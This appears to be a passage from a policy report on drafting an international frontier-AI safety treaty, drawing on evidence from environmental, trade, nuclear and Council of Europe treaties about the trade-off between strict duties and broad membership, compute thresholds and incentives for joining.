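Because the models' results differ so much, a drafter should also look at what states did when earlier treaties became stricter or larger. Most of the statistical evidence comes from environmental and trade agreements. Neither subject is much like frontier AI, but both have enough treaties, or enough years of data, for comparison.

### Environmental treaties

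In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) ran one of the broadest tests. They collected 211 global environmental treaties and protocols concluded since 1950, all open to every state, and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. They expected precise targets, monitoring and enforcement to discourage states from ratifying, and financial or technical help, dispute settlement procedures and secretariats to encourage them.

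They read each text and recorded, as a yes or no, whether it had each of these features. A treaty counted as having specific obligations if it set a numerical target, such as a percentage cut in emissions. They had tried finer scales but couldn't apply them reliably to such different treaties.

Older treaties have had longer to gain members, so the statistical model estimates ratifications per year and multiplies by the number of years a treaty has been open:

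Predicted ratifications = years open × e^(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is 1 if the treaty has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. For numerical targets, b is −0.356. Since e^−0.356 is 0.70, the model predicts 30% fewer ratifications for a treaty with a target than for an otherwise similar one without. The model is a negative binomial regression, which is designed for counts that vary widely. It also controls for a treaty's subject and for whether the treaty protects something countries share.

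The last column of the table gives 95% confidence ranges, calculated from the published standard errors. If a range includes zero, we can't tell from the study whether the feature raises or lowers ratification.

| Feature of the text | Estimated effect on ratifications | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
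| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |
| An existing body as secretariat | −16% | −40% to +19% |

Only one of the three strict features clearly reduced ratification. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't necessarily need to weaken treaties to gain members. That is reasonable, but the ranges for monitoring and enforcement are wide enough that either feature could reduce a treaty's membership by a fifth without this study detecting it.

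The estimated effect of assistance is too large to take literally. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the exponent in the formula adds up to about 2.09, which gives 8 ratifications a year, or 64 over eight years. The actual number in the study's data was 109. Removing the numerical targets raises the prediction to 92, while removing the assistance for developing countries instead lowers it to 9. It's hard to believe that a global climate treaty would have attracted only nine states without that assistance. More likely, negotiators who want nearly every country to join tend to include assistance, so the estimate partly reflects their aim. Bernauer and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

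Treaties about problems that countries share had 45% fewer ratifications than treaties about domestic problems. This fits the theory of free riding and is discouraging for a treaty against AI catastrophes, which would protect outsiders as well as members.

The 2010 working paper version of *Is There a 'Depth versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* found a weaker effect for numerical targets than the published article did. It covered 212 treaties and estimated that targets reduced ratifications by 13%, but the effect wasn't statistically significant, with a range from a 37% reduction to a 23% increase. The working paper's main model also included voting rules, regular meetings and three separate types of dispute settlement. The published article combined the three types and moved most of the other variables to a secondary check, where the main results held.

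The published estimate of −30% lies within the working paper's range, so the two versions don't contradict each other. But the size of the effect, and whether it counts as significant, depends on modeling choices. A drafter can reasonably expect a treaty with a numerical limit to attract fewer members, but shouldn't rely on the 30% figure.

The yes-or-no coding matters even more for AI. A treaty that limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP and one that limits them to 10^23 would both score 1 for obligations, although the second limit is a thousand times lower. Both a government's annual report on itself and foreign inspections of a data centre could count as monitoring. Bernauer and colleagues say that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions in their sample may be "little more than nominal". If so, the study shows that states don't mind weak monitoring, which isn't surprising.

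### World trade rules as they gained members

Bernauer and colleagues compared different treaties. Another way to test the trade-off is to follow a single regime as it grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a 2021 draft by David Bearce, Max Chernoff and Cody Eldredge, does this for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995.

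They measure width by counting each year's members. They measure depth by results, as the extra trade between two countries when both belong. To estimate it they use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Their main dataset has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in a single year between 1948 and 2012. They remove the influence of anything permanent about a pair of countries and anything that affected either country's trade as a whole in a given year. They then let the effect of membership vary with the size of the regime:

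Effect of joint membership = b₁ + b₂ × ln(number of members)

If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, membership increases trade at first but does so less as more countries join.

They found this pattern for both institutions. When the GATT had about ten members, joint membership raised imports by roughly 20%. Once it passed about 60 members, around 1964, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The WTO's effect was largest in 1995, when it had 98 members by their count, and was insignificant by 2005, when it had 148. They put the 1995 effect at 0.39 on a logarithmic scale, or about 48% more trade, but the coefficients in the same draft imply 0.67, so the 1995 estimate is doubtful.

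The evidence of a decline is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. In the main analysis, the GATT's b₂ is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.05, which is compatible with no decline. Under a second method, which keeps pairs of countries that traded nothing, the GATT showed no effect at any membership size, while the WTO's effect still faded at about 125 members. With another dataset, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared.

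Even the WTO result has another possible explanation. The WTO gained members steadily after 1995, so anything else that made membership less valuable over those years would look like an effect of size.

Bearce and his co-authors blame the practice of deciding by consensus, which lets any member block a decision. As membership grew, agreeing on new rules became harder, and governments replaced the tariffs they had given up with other barriers that the rules didn't cover. Under the GATT, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that, but one member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. By December 2019, the United States had blocked appointments until only one judge remained, and the court needed three to hear a case.

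Consensus also takes time. Cihon and colleagues' figures fit this account, with 8 months for 19 countries in 1947 and 91 months for 125 parties in the Uruguay Round. So does the Tokyo Round, which took 74 months and ended in 1979. The round after Uruguay, which began in Doha in 2001, effectively ended without a full agreement after 14 years. But the number of members can't explain everything. Four rounds between 1949 and 1961 had only 20 to 40 members and still produced much smaller tariff cuts than the 1947 round, probably because governments had already made the easiest cuts.

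If the computation a developer needs keeps halving every eight months as algorithms improve, a compute threshold proposed at the start of talks would be too high by a factor of two after 8 months and by a factor of about 2,700 after 91 months.

### Kyoto and Paris

The two main climate agreements took nearly opposite approaches. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets, but only for richer countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included almost every country and let each government write its own target. Members are legally required to submit a target and report on progress, but not to meet the target.

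The United States, then the largest emitter, signed Kyoto but never ratified it. In July 1997 the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Under its minimum participation clause, Kyoto could take effect only if the richer countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. Without the United States, it couldn't reach that figure unless Russia joined.

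Russia already had generous terms. Its target under the Kyoto Protocol allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, and its economy had shrunk so much since then that it could expect to have spare permits to sell. It ratified in 2004, and the treaty took effect the next year. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

Governments then made Kyoto stricter with the Doha Amendment of 2012, which set a second round of deeper cuts. Japan, New Zealand and Russia declined to take new targets. The amendment entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day its commitment period ended.

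The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* lists each country's targets and emissions. For the Paris Agreement, the table below counts only countries that unconditionally pledged to cut total emissions, with the pledge covering nearly all greenhouse gases. This excludes China, whose pledge allowed its emissions to rise with its economy.

| Agreement | Countries with firm targets, as share of world emissions | Average target for those countries |
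|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, first round | 27% in 2005 | 3% cut |
| Kyoto, second round (Doha) | 13% in 2012 | 20% cut |
| Paris, first pledges | 36% in 2016 | 28% cut |

Most targets are relative to 1990, and the averages give small countries as much weight as large ones. Between the two Kyoto rounds, targets became much tighter and coverage halved, as the trade-off predicts. But coverage also fell for reasons other than strictness. Japan, for instance, objected to accepting new limits while the United States and China had none.

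The Paris Agreement is weak evidence that a treaty can escape the trade-off. Coverage and ambition both rose, but governments choose their own targets and may miss them without penalty, so the targets are a poor measure of stringency. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators left most of the agreement legally undemanding so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The United States nevertheless left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026.

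*Collective Reciprocity* uses a synthetic control to estimate how the treaties affected emissions. This method builds a comparison group from countries without firm targets, weighting them so that the group's past emissions followed a similar path to those of the countries with targets. If the two paths diverge after the treaty begins, the treaty may be the cause.

When the analysis adjusts for income and democracy, Kyoto's estimated effect on emissions is an increase of 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Without that adjustment, emissions in countries with targets were lower than in the comparison group by 25% of their 1990 level, but those countries were also richer and more democratic. For Paris, the estimate is a reduction of 1%, also indistinguishable from zero.

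The paper concludes that neither treaty lowered emissions, but its figures don't rule out a reduction. The 95% range for Kyoto runs from a reduction of 16% of 1990 emissions to an increase of 18%. For Paris it runs from a reduction of 8% to an increase of 5%. Nada Maamoun estimated in 2019 that Kyoto had reduced members' emissions by about 7%, while in 2017 Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found very little evidence of any effect. A 7% reduction is well within the paper's range for Kyoto, so these results may all reflect the same modest effect, measured with different amounts of noise.

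The Paris estimate has two other weaknesses. Almost every country joined, so the paper compares 40 countries that made firm pledges with others that made looser ones. If the agreement led both groups to cut emissions equally, the comparison would show no effect. The paper also leaves out China, the world's largest emitter, along with India and a few other countries, because they received so much foreign funding for emissions projects.

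The method can detect some treaty effects. It found that the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a group of refrigerant gases, reduced emissions of those gases.

### States choose treaties, and drafters choose texts

Kyoto's apparent 25% reduction clearly illustrates a selection effect. The states that accept a treaty differ from those that refuse, often in ways that would have made them behave differently anyway. Income and democracy predicted which countries took firm targets under Kyoto, Doha and Paris, but greater exposure to heat, floods and rising seas didn't make a country more likely to take one. The first members of a frontier AI treaty might likewise look safer than outsiders only because their developers already tested their models carefully.

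Ratification counts are distorted by a different kind of selection, because drafters try to avoid provisions that would drive states away. Suppose inspections would halve the membership of an arms treaty but wouldn't affect a fisheries treaty. Sensible drafters would put inspections only in the fisheries treaty. A researcher who compared the two treaties would find that the one with inspections had plenty of members, and might conclude that inspections don't reduce membership.

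Bernauer and colleagues recognise this and think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter states, but they give two reasons to believe the problem isn't severe. If drafters could tailor every text to what states would accept, most treaties should end up with similar numbers of members, but the totals vary enormously. The main results also hold when they look separately at large and small countries, rich and poor ones, or democracies and autocracies. These checks show that drafters often misjudge what states will accept, but drafters may still have tried to tailor their texts to it, so some bias probably remains.

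The data exclude texts that negotiators never finished. A similar study of arms control would miss the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that states failed to agree on in 2001, although that failure may be more informative about the drawbacks of strictness than many successful treaties are.

Counting ratifications also treats all states as equal. Kyoto did much better than the model predicted, even though the United States never ratified it. The separate results for the most populous and richest countries partly address this problem, since they suggest that powerful states react to treaty texts much as others do. But these results are averages, and a drafter needs to know how one or two particular governments will react.

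### Findings that carry over to frontier AI

The lesson about consensus applies best to AI treaties, because a country can veto a safety rule as easily as a tariff cut. There is also some evidence that a treaty can avoid giving every country a veto without losing members. In the published environmental study, treaties that required unanimity didn't attract significantly more ratifications. In the working paper, treaties with majority voting attracted 49% more, though the evidence for this was weak. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, but two vetoes would still obstruct a treaty much less than 125 would.

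Help with compliance might attract countries that host data centres or hope to develop advanced AI. In the environmental study, the effect of assistance was strongest among the poorest 10% and 25% of countries. This result provides very little evidence about how to win over the two leading countries, which don't need help to build a testing institute.

Monitoring apparently doesn't drive states away from environmental treaties, but this finding is much less likely to carry over to AI treaties. Reporting on pollution rarely exposes a military secret or a company's most valuable product, whereas inspecting a frontier AI laboratory could expose both. A drafter may reasonably hope that a duty to report large training runs won't drive states away, but environmental treaties don't justify the same confidence about foreign inspectors.

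Climate treaties are an imperfect comparison for AI treaties because slowing climate change depends on countries' combined emissions cuts. Kyoto could do some good without the United States, whereas an AI treaty might do almost none without a critical state. On the other hand, each of Kyoto's dozens of members could hope that the rest would make the cuts, while the two countries at the frontier of AI would find it much harder to leave the effort to others.

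An AI safety treaty that lets each government write its own plan could repeat the problem with the Paris Agreement. Nearly every state might join, and most might do what they had planned to do anyway. Researchers could detect this sooner than they did with climate change if governments began recording their developers' training runs, safety tests and security measures before the treaty took effect. The Kyoto comparison was possible only because emissions records go back decades. Without similar records for AI, nobody will be able to tell whether a treaty changed developers' behaviour or careful states happened to sign it.

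## Write obligations that need not be the same for everyone

Drafters have several options between one rule for all members and plans that governments write for themselves. They can place the heavy duties on the states or activities that could cause a catastrophe and ask much less of everyone else. As Gilligan argued, such a treaty need not be limited to what its most reluctant member would accept. But each option involves a trade-off, and past treaties show how these options can fail.

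### Keep the scope narrow

The simplest approach is to leave out whatever states can't agree on. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom could not agree on the inspections that a ban on all nuclear tests would need, so they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. More than a hundred countries joined, and radioactive fallout declined. But testing moved underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place, and the arms race continued.

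The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout because most fallout came from the kinds of test it banned. It did little to stop new weapons because states could still develop them by testing underground. A drafter who wants to leave something out of an AI treaty should therefore ask whether a developer could use the gap to build a dangerous system the treaty is meant to prevent. Leaving out deepfakes would be fairly safe, but leaving out military laboratories would let them build such a system.

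In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposed an AI agreement. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article about the proposal, the agreement would cover only four dangers: cyber attacks on targets such as power grids or nuclear command systems, help with making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and highly autonomous systems that their operators can't control.

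The article's claim that nobody disputes these four risks is too strong, since it also calls loss of control the most debated of them. Countries might find it even harder to agree on manipulation. China's draft for the cybercrime convention would make it an offence to deliberately spread false information with AI, and American negotiators would probably see a similar clause in a safety treaty as a licence for censorship. The proposal would lose little by dropping manipulation.

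A narrow treaty also gives negotiators less to trade. Many poorer countries mainly want access to AI, and a treaty that covers only extreme risks offers them nothing except safety.

### Give different states different duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The five states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members must never acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

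About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a treaty can combine strict duties with very broad membership. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also help explain why the number is so low.

The unequal duties caused resentment from the start. Governments without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and in 1967 the United States offered to open its own civilian sites to inspectors too. The disarmament duty had no target or deadline, and the world's stockpile kept growing for 16 years after the treaty took effect in 1970, reaching about 70,000 warheads. India never joined. In 1998, after it tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its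 prime minister, defended its policy in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Frustration over disarmament also led many members to negotiate the nuclear ban treaty of 2017.

States without nuclear weapons had some leverage while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was temporary, because they could threaten to let it lapse when its original 25-year term ended. They can no longer do so, because the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed statement. States seem to accept unequal duties more easily when the inequality has an end date, as with the Montreal Protocol's grace periods for developing countries.

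The European Parliament has called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation to cover technologies with global security implications. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. A close copy would be a poor fit for frontier AI because it would let the United States and China continue training the most capable systems while every other country gave them up. That would limit the number of critical states but do nothing about the two that are already critical. An AI treaty has to place its heaviest duties on the leading states, which is the reverse of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

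### Let computation trigger the heavy duties

A compute threshold can give states different obligations without naming any country. The same rule applies to every state, but at first only a few have developers large enough to be affected. Suppose the hypothetical treaty described earlier had three levels of obligation.

| What triggers the duty | What the state must do | Who would face it first |
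|---|---|---|
| Joining the treaty | Ban unapproved training above the threshold and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Every member |
| Having a large data centre | Keep a register of customers who rent large amounts of computing power | The United States, China and other host countries |
| Having a developer or a training run above the threshold | Require a safety assessment and admit inspectors | The United States and China |

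Under such a treaty, a country whose developers catch up takes on the heavier duties without another round of ratification. The same standard also applies to every large training run, so no government has to accept a looser limit for a rival. But a government that signs early can't know how much the treaty will eventually require of it.

The last trigger covers both developers and training runs because developers can rent computers abroad. If the rule applied only to companies based in member countries, it would miss training runs there by companies from non-member countries. If it applied only to computers in member countries, members' own companies could avoid it by training elsewhere.

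The Strategic Foresight Group suggests a threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art". As evidence that governments might agree on this, GCSP cites South Korea's AI law and a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260, both of which use a figure near 10^26. Two members of the US Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that aims for something similar.

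Countries can agree on a threshold more easily than on what should happen above it. In the same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to design a scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rejects compulsory licensing. Even if a treaty adopted the threshold that all three countries use, they could still disagree widely about whether a regulator may stop a training run.

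Where the threshold is set within the range also affects which models it covers. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold at the bottom of the range would have covered Grok 4, but one at the top would not have.

Better algorithms soon make a compute threshold out of date, wherever it is first set. The table below uses the halving times from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues to show how much computation would later be enough to match a system that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

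| Time after the treaty sets the line | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 years | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

On the middle estimate, a developer could build the same system after two years with an eighth of the computation, and the treaty would not apply to it. Developers can also make a system more capable without adding much training computation, either by training a small model on a larger model's answers or by letting a finished model use more computation on each problem.

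A fixed line also becomes too broad as computing power gets cheaper. If training runs grow fourfold each year, developers using a hundredth of the leaders' computing power will cross the line a little over three years after the leaders do. By then their models may be far behind the frontier. The regulator would have to assess many ordinary systems, while missing a dangerous one trained efficiently enough to stay below the line.

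The proposal's capability test might help, but it is seriously flawed as worded. If the rule applies only to systems that exceed both the compute threshold and the previous state of the art, a developer could build a copy of last year's most dangerous model without any assessment. A fixed test would be better, such as whether the system gives a non-expert substantial help in making a pathogen. Regulators could use the compute threshold to decide which systems to test, and the test results to decide what to do about those systems.

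Under the proposal, the threshold would be reviewed as algorithms improve, so the treaty needs a way to change the number without a full amendment. The 1974 convention on safety at sea offers a model. Most technical amendments to it take effect automatically unless more than a third of members, or members with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object. The convention it replaced required two thirds of members to accept each amendment explicitly, and some amendments never took effect. But the 1974 convention gives governments at least a year to object, and on the middle estimate the computation needed falls by almost two thirds in that time.

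An AI treaty could instead lower its threshold every few months on a fixed schedule unless members voted to stop. But lowering the threshold would bring more countries under the heaviest duties, and states that joined when their duties were light would have good reason to vote for a pause.

### Minimum standards, opt-outs and reservations

A treaty can also set a minimum and let members go further. Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that framework conventions usually work this way. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, suggests taxes and price policies to reduce smoking but lets governments do more. If an AI treaty set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the European Union could still keep its own rules for models above 10^25 FLOP.

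Governments may treat the minimum as all they need to do. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the slow pace of emissions cuts partly to the lack of concrete duties in the UN climate convention. Rivals in AI seem even more likely to stop at the minimum, since a government that exceeds it may give up some of its lead.

Trade rules can also turn a minimum standard into a maximum. If members had to admit every model that another member had approved, a stricter country could no longer keep out models that fell short of its own standards. A drafter can avoid this by letting members refuse such models, much as Convention 108+ lets EU countries keep their stricter rules on data exports.

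An opt-out goes further by freeing a state from a duty altogether. The whaling convention of 1946 lets a member avoid a new rule by objecting to it in time. When the members voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Norway is still a member, and the suspension doesn't bind it. An opt-out tends to attract the states that most dislike a rule, which may be the states the rule was meant for. In an AI treaty, an opt-out from safety assessments would be tolerable for a country with no frontier developers, but having China or the United States as a member on those terms would be useless.

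Time limits can reduce the damage from exemptions. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court let new members reject the court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes by their nationals or on their territory. France and Colombia used this option, and both are now fully bound. Seven years would be far too long for frontier AI, but a government might accept inspections more readily if it first had twelve months to secure its military sites.

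Reservations are harder to control because each state writes its own. A drafter can prohibit them for the articles on training, testing and inspection and allow them elsewhere. The problem grows if there are several protocols, since states may ratify different ones with different reservations. Members may then struggle to work out which duties they owe one another.

### Settle some duties now and others later

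A framework convention lets states begin cooperating before they agree on the details. It usually creates a secretariat and a regular conference of members to organise later protocols, which normally only members of the convention can join.

Villalobos and Maas, who research AI governance and international law, think the world could end up with two competing AI treaties if there is no framework convention. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules light enough to protect their lead. Countries from the Global South, perhaps led by China, might respond with a treaty that combined stricter safety rules with duties to share AI's benefits. A framework convention could bring both groups together by including general duties on safety and benefit-sharing.

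They also argue that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to settle every rule now. Treaties are very hard to amend, so a detailed text written in a hurry could lock in mistakes for decades. Protocols would let governments wait for better evidence.

The obvious objection is that the wait for later agreements can be very long. The table gives the gaps that Villalobos and Maas report between the date each convention took effect and the dates its later agreements did. The last column counts from the date of the convention itself, which is more relevant to a drafter who has just finished a text.

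| Convention | Later agreement | Gap between taking effect | From the convention's date to the later agreement taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 4 months | 3.8 years |
| Climate change, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years | 12.8 years |
| Climate change, 1992 | Paris Agreement | 22 years | 24.5 years |
| Biological diversity, 1992 | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years | 11.3 years |
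| Biological diversity, 1992 | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years | 22.4 years |

Montreal looks very fast in the third column because the ozone convention took three and a half years to enter into force, and governments negotiated the protocol in the meantime. Even so, almost four years passed between the convention's adoption and binding limits. At the estimated rate of halving every eight months, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall about fiftyfold in that time. Over ten years it would fall about 33,000-fold, though the estimate is unreliable over so long a period.

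These delays don't prove that splitting a treaty in two makes it slower. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. The same disagreements might have delayed a single detailed treaty just as much. Either way, drafters can't count on having a protocol in place before the danger arises.

They propose a hybrid convention, with general duties on most subjects and precise ones wherever states already agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules for moving waste between countries and leaving liability for accidents to a protocol. This approach risks long delays, since states adopted the liability protocol in 1999 and it had still not taken effect 25 years later.

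Villalobos and Maas would have the convention itself ban certain AI systems. Candidates include highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or that people could easily misuse. An international body would start checking compliance immediately. If states refused a full verification system, the convention would create a basic one that the conference of members could expand without a protocol. The convention would also list the protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

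The plan depends on finding subjects that states really agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions from 2024 in which governments endorsed AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Governments can all support that phrase because it doesn't commit them to anything definite. Negotiators would have to specify, for example, how far ahead a banned system could plan, and the agreement might disappear once they tried. The political evidence is also dated, because the United States has since become much more hostile to global AI rules.

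Precise rules can be useful even if they cover only what states already agree to do and may therefore require very little. A limit that requires no change today can constrain developers within a year if they would otherwise have passed it, and inspections would be valuable even if the first inspectors found no violations. Deadlines for negotiating protocols are less convincing, because a government can attend every meeting and still refuse to agree, as has happened for more than half a century under the disarmament duty in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

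The hybrid is still the best version of the framework approach for catastrophic risk, provided that drafters are strict about what they postpone. The original text needs to include the threshold, the safety assessments and the first inspections. Benefit-sharing and liability can wait for a protocol, because delaying them would be unfair to some countries but wouldn't let a dangerous system through.

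### The Council of Europe's convention as a worked case

The Council of Europe's AI convention uses several of these devices. It sets minimum duties, lets governments choose how to treat companies, exempts national security, and allows later protocols. Its negotiators openly weighed strictness against membership. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved, found that the European Commission and many EU governments considered broad participation more important than an ambitious text. They could accept a less ambitious text because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the convention required.

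**Private companies.** The first public drafts covered both public and private uses of AI. The United States wanted the convention to bind only public bodies and companies acting for them. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration had little power to regulate companies without one. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

The Commission proposed to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. The United States insisted on an opt-in, under which the convention's detailed duties would cover private companies only if a government chose to apply them. The practical difference is that an opt-out would have required Washington to publicly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

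The draft of July 2023 dropped direct coverage of private companies, and the opt-in largely prevailed in the final text. However, the Commission secured a requirement that every member address the risks from private AI in some way and declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take other measures. Campaigners objected that most of the risks came from the private sector. Companies apparently saw little to fear, since far fewer of their representatives attended the meetings after the July draft appeared.

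On national security, the two sides swapped positions. The United States wanted the stricter option of covering it in the convention, partly to keep out China, which it expected would then be unable to join without accepting limits on its security services. EU governments had just excluded military, defence and national security uses from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. The United States conceded, and Article 3 exempts such activities, adding only an understanding that governments will conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law.

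Softening the text on companies did bring in signatures from the four governments that had asked for the opt-in. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day, in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. But none of the four has ratified yet, and Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump.

Only the European Union and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified the convention by the end of October 2026, three fewer than it needs. It can't take effect until at least three months after it has enough ratifications, so it is not in force in December 2026. Even if three more governments had ratified in November, it could not take effect before March 2027.

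Portfolio reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He explains that a government can show its support by signing, without having to change its own laws yet. Ratifying brings more scrutiny but not much more credit. The EU could ratify first because it already had most of the necessary law.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* presents the exemptions as a warning that UN talks may not produce a binding AI treaty. The convention is limited evidence for that, because its negotiators did agree on a binding text. It is better evidence that weakening a text may not be enough to get governments to ratify it.

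China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations. Hoxtell describes the convention as open to every state, but Villalobos and Maas point out that states outside the original group need the members' unanimous consent to join. Any one member could therefore keep China out, so the same rule would be a serious defect in a treaty on frontier AI.

**Catastrophic risk.** The convention has no compute threshold, no required tests for dangerous capabilities and no rule that would stop a training run. Members must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. These duties could be read to cover a catastrophe, since mass death would violate the right to life, but the convention generally excludes national defence and research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use.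 A frontier system could therefore escape its developers' control during training, and the convention would not have required anyone to assess it.

The EU's declaration on companies doesn't clearly close this gap. The text in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, but doesn't mention developing them. If a company trained a dangerous model and kept it inside its own laboratory, the declaration might apply only if running the model there counted as using it.

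## Make joining worth more than staying out

Weakening the Council of Europe's convention brought in signatures but few ratifications. Drafters can instead keep the duties strict and change what a state gains by accepting them. A club does this by giving its members a benefit that outsiders don't get. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the talks on a plastics treaty, gives two reasons for limiting trade with outsiders: the limits encourage them to join and discourage free riding.

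### The condition for joining

A state that stays out of a treaty avoids the cost of complying. It usually loses some safety too, because its own laboratories stay careless and the members may do less without it. The difference is what it saves by free riding. A government that considers only its own interests will join if:

B + P > C − S

B is the benefit reserved for members, P is the penalty the state avoids by joining, C is the cost of compliance, and S is the safety the state would lose by staying out.

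In the earlier example of ten equal states, the most ambitious treaty gives each member a payoff of 50, but a state that leaves gets 81.5. It saves 49.5 in costs and loses 18 in safety, so rewards and penalties must together be worth at least 31.5 to keep it in. The table shows this minimum for less ambitious versions that all ten states join.

| Share of joint optimum | Effort per member | Payoff to each member | Reward and penalty needed |
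|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.5 | 28.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 37.5 | 3.5 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 43.9 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 8 | 48.0 | 17.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 50.0 | 31.5 |

Going from 80% to 100% gives each member only 2 more but raises the necessary incentive by 14.2. A drafter with limited rewards to offer should therefore stop well short of the strictest version.

Penalties become stronger as a treaty gains members, because an outsider loses access to more countries. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of t on every outsider without losing anything itself. Under the most ambitious treaty, a state deciding whether to become the kth member saves (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by staying out, but faces a total penalty of t(k − 1). It joins if k is at most 3 + 2t. Without penalties, the treaty has three members, as before. A penalty of 1 from each member raises that to five, and a penalty of 3.5 raises it to all ten.

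A strict treaty can have many members if they can withhold something valuable from states that stay out. But real penalties often hurt the states that impose them, so those states may decide against using them.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty of this kind protects the ozone layer, which filters out harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators, spray cans and solvents were destroying the layer. Twenty-four countries signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987. Its first limits were fairly mild. Rich countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then reduce it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to half from July 1998.

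From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from countries outside it. From 1993, they also could not export CFCs to those countries or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from them. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its customers as membership grew, and one that stayed out to keep using them would lose its suppliers. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* explains that an outsider could escape the trade ban if the members found that it was complying with the protocol anyway.

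The ban seems to have been a major reason South Korea, a growing exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join as a state, but it cut its CFC use on the protocol's timetable to avoid losing trade.

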